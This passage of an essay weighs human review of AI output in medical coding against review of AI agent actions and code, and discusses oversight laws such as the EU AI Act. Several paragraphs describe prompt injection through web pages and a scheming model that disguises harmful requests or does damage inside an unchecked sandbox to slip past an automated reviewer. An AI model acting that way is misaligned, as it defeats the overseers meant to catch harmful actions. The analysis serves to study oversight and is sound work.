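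Liu and Gao, whose AI reviewers accepted false assurances that code was safe, found that telling the models to be skeptical didn't reliably help. Having a model verify each assurance in a separate step, then showing it which ones had failed, raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for one model. A second model's gain was smaller and not significant. For a coding department, this suggests asking a model "Does the record support pneumonia?" as a separate question instead of adding "check carefully" to its instructions.

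AI review doesn't necessarily lighten the workload of the remaining human reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume, though those with the most work may have been the most likely to use AI. A hospital that adds an AI check should measure how many errors the AI and the coder catch together.

### Where the comparison with coding breaks down

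Coding is in several ways an easy case for human review:

| | Medical coding | Agent actions | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Detailed official guidelines | A request that may be vague | Specifications and team conventions, often incomplete |
| Something to check against | The patient's record | Sometimes only the command itself | The code, its tests and its stated purpose |
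| Later checks | Audits by hospitals and insurers | Often none until something goes wrong | Tests, bug reports and breakdowns |
| Undoing a mistake | Correct the claim and repay the money | Sometimes impossible | Easy to remove the code, harder to repair the damage |

If medical coders with a rulebook and the full record still miss many errors, people who have neither will probably struggle more. But staying alert is unusually hard in medical coding, because coders make the same kind of decision dozens or hundreds of times a day. Their employer may also earn more when certain errors get through. A programmer reviewing a colleague's design has more varied work and usually no financial interest in a particular bug, so poor catch rates among coders wouldn't prove that careful review is impossible elsewhere.

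Some approval problems don't arise in medical coding. Sampled audits can replace some approvals of codes, but an audit can't restore a deleted database or make a leaked password secret again. Actions like these need a check beforehand, and people will take the checks seriously only if there are few enough of them. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Sometimes a reviewer can't judge the output no matter how long they look at it. The file-damage study gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py," which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A coder who doubts a diagnosis can read further, but the prompt contains nothing more to read. If no available expert can tell good output from bad, there is no reference standard for calculating a catch rate. Planting errors doesn't fully solve this, because people can plant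 only the kinds of error they already know how to recognize.

We also can't learn much from coding about errors that a person or an AI model causes on purpose. The software suggested pneumonia for the hip patient by mistake, but an attacker can hide instructions for an agent in a web page (*prompt injection*) and choose an action that reviewers are likely to overlook. A model with its own goals could also choose such an action. Testing reviewers with planted copies of past mistakes would then make review look better than it is, because the next harmful action may be designed to look different. Random audits are also weaker here, because auditing 2% of actions would miss a single harmful one 98% of the time.

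AI reviewers have the same problem. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't protect against a *scheming* model, one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. Human reviewers usually lack this protection.

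### Laws that require a human decision

Governments often respond to these risks by requiring a human to be involved. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Unusually, it mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Companies that supply these systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard or override the output.

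Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. The physicians who reasoned less accurately after seeing planted errors had all taken 20 hours of training in AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes an earlier warning from the European Parliament that human correction isn't feasible in every case, and that safeguards need to include safe design as well as training. A supplier could explain automation bias well to every overseer, but the employer who buys the system might still allow only ten seconds per decision.

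The duty doesn't apply yet because an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

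California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's AI from denying care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional can do that, after considering the patient's own medical history. A doctor who signed denials in batches, as ProPublica reported Cigna's doctors did, would meet the requirement that a doctor decide but could hardly have considered each history. The act sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to measure how many wrong recommendations their doctors overrule.

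The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy because people may accept AI output without enough scrutiny. It cites three studies already described here, which are the flight simulation with students, the mammogram experiment and the trial of AI-trained physicians. It therefore supports the general concern but adds no measurement of people who approve AI output all day under a quota.

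For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. He thinks these policies can do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who approved the decision. A coder who has to approve 35 diagnostic tests an hour is in much the same position when a wrong code leads to a false claim.

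Defenders of these rules can reply that human review has value even if it catches few errors, because someone has to answer for the decision and the person affected needs someone who can hear an appeal and change the outcome. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) similarly argues that clinicians should remain accountable for diagnoses made with AI. Gitau also acknowledges that time pressure and automation bias undermine that accountability, and that responsibility remains unsettled when a clinician accepts a bad recommendation.

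The reply is a good argument for accountable people and a right of appeal, but neither requires a person to approve every output. A hospital can hold the manager who chose the software responsible for its errors, and an insurer can have a doctor hear appeals without looking at the software's recommendation. Appeals also help only people who know that something went wrong and have the energy to contest it, so hardly anyone would appeal a missing code for a fall from a ladder.

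Green proposes conditions on using algorithms rather than simply removing people from these decisions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could then review its case. Independent recoding and planted errors could supply that evidence for coding software. For an AI agent that can delete a company's records, planted commands like Anthropic's could supply part of it, though they would reveal little about an agent that was trying to avoid being caught.
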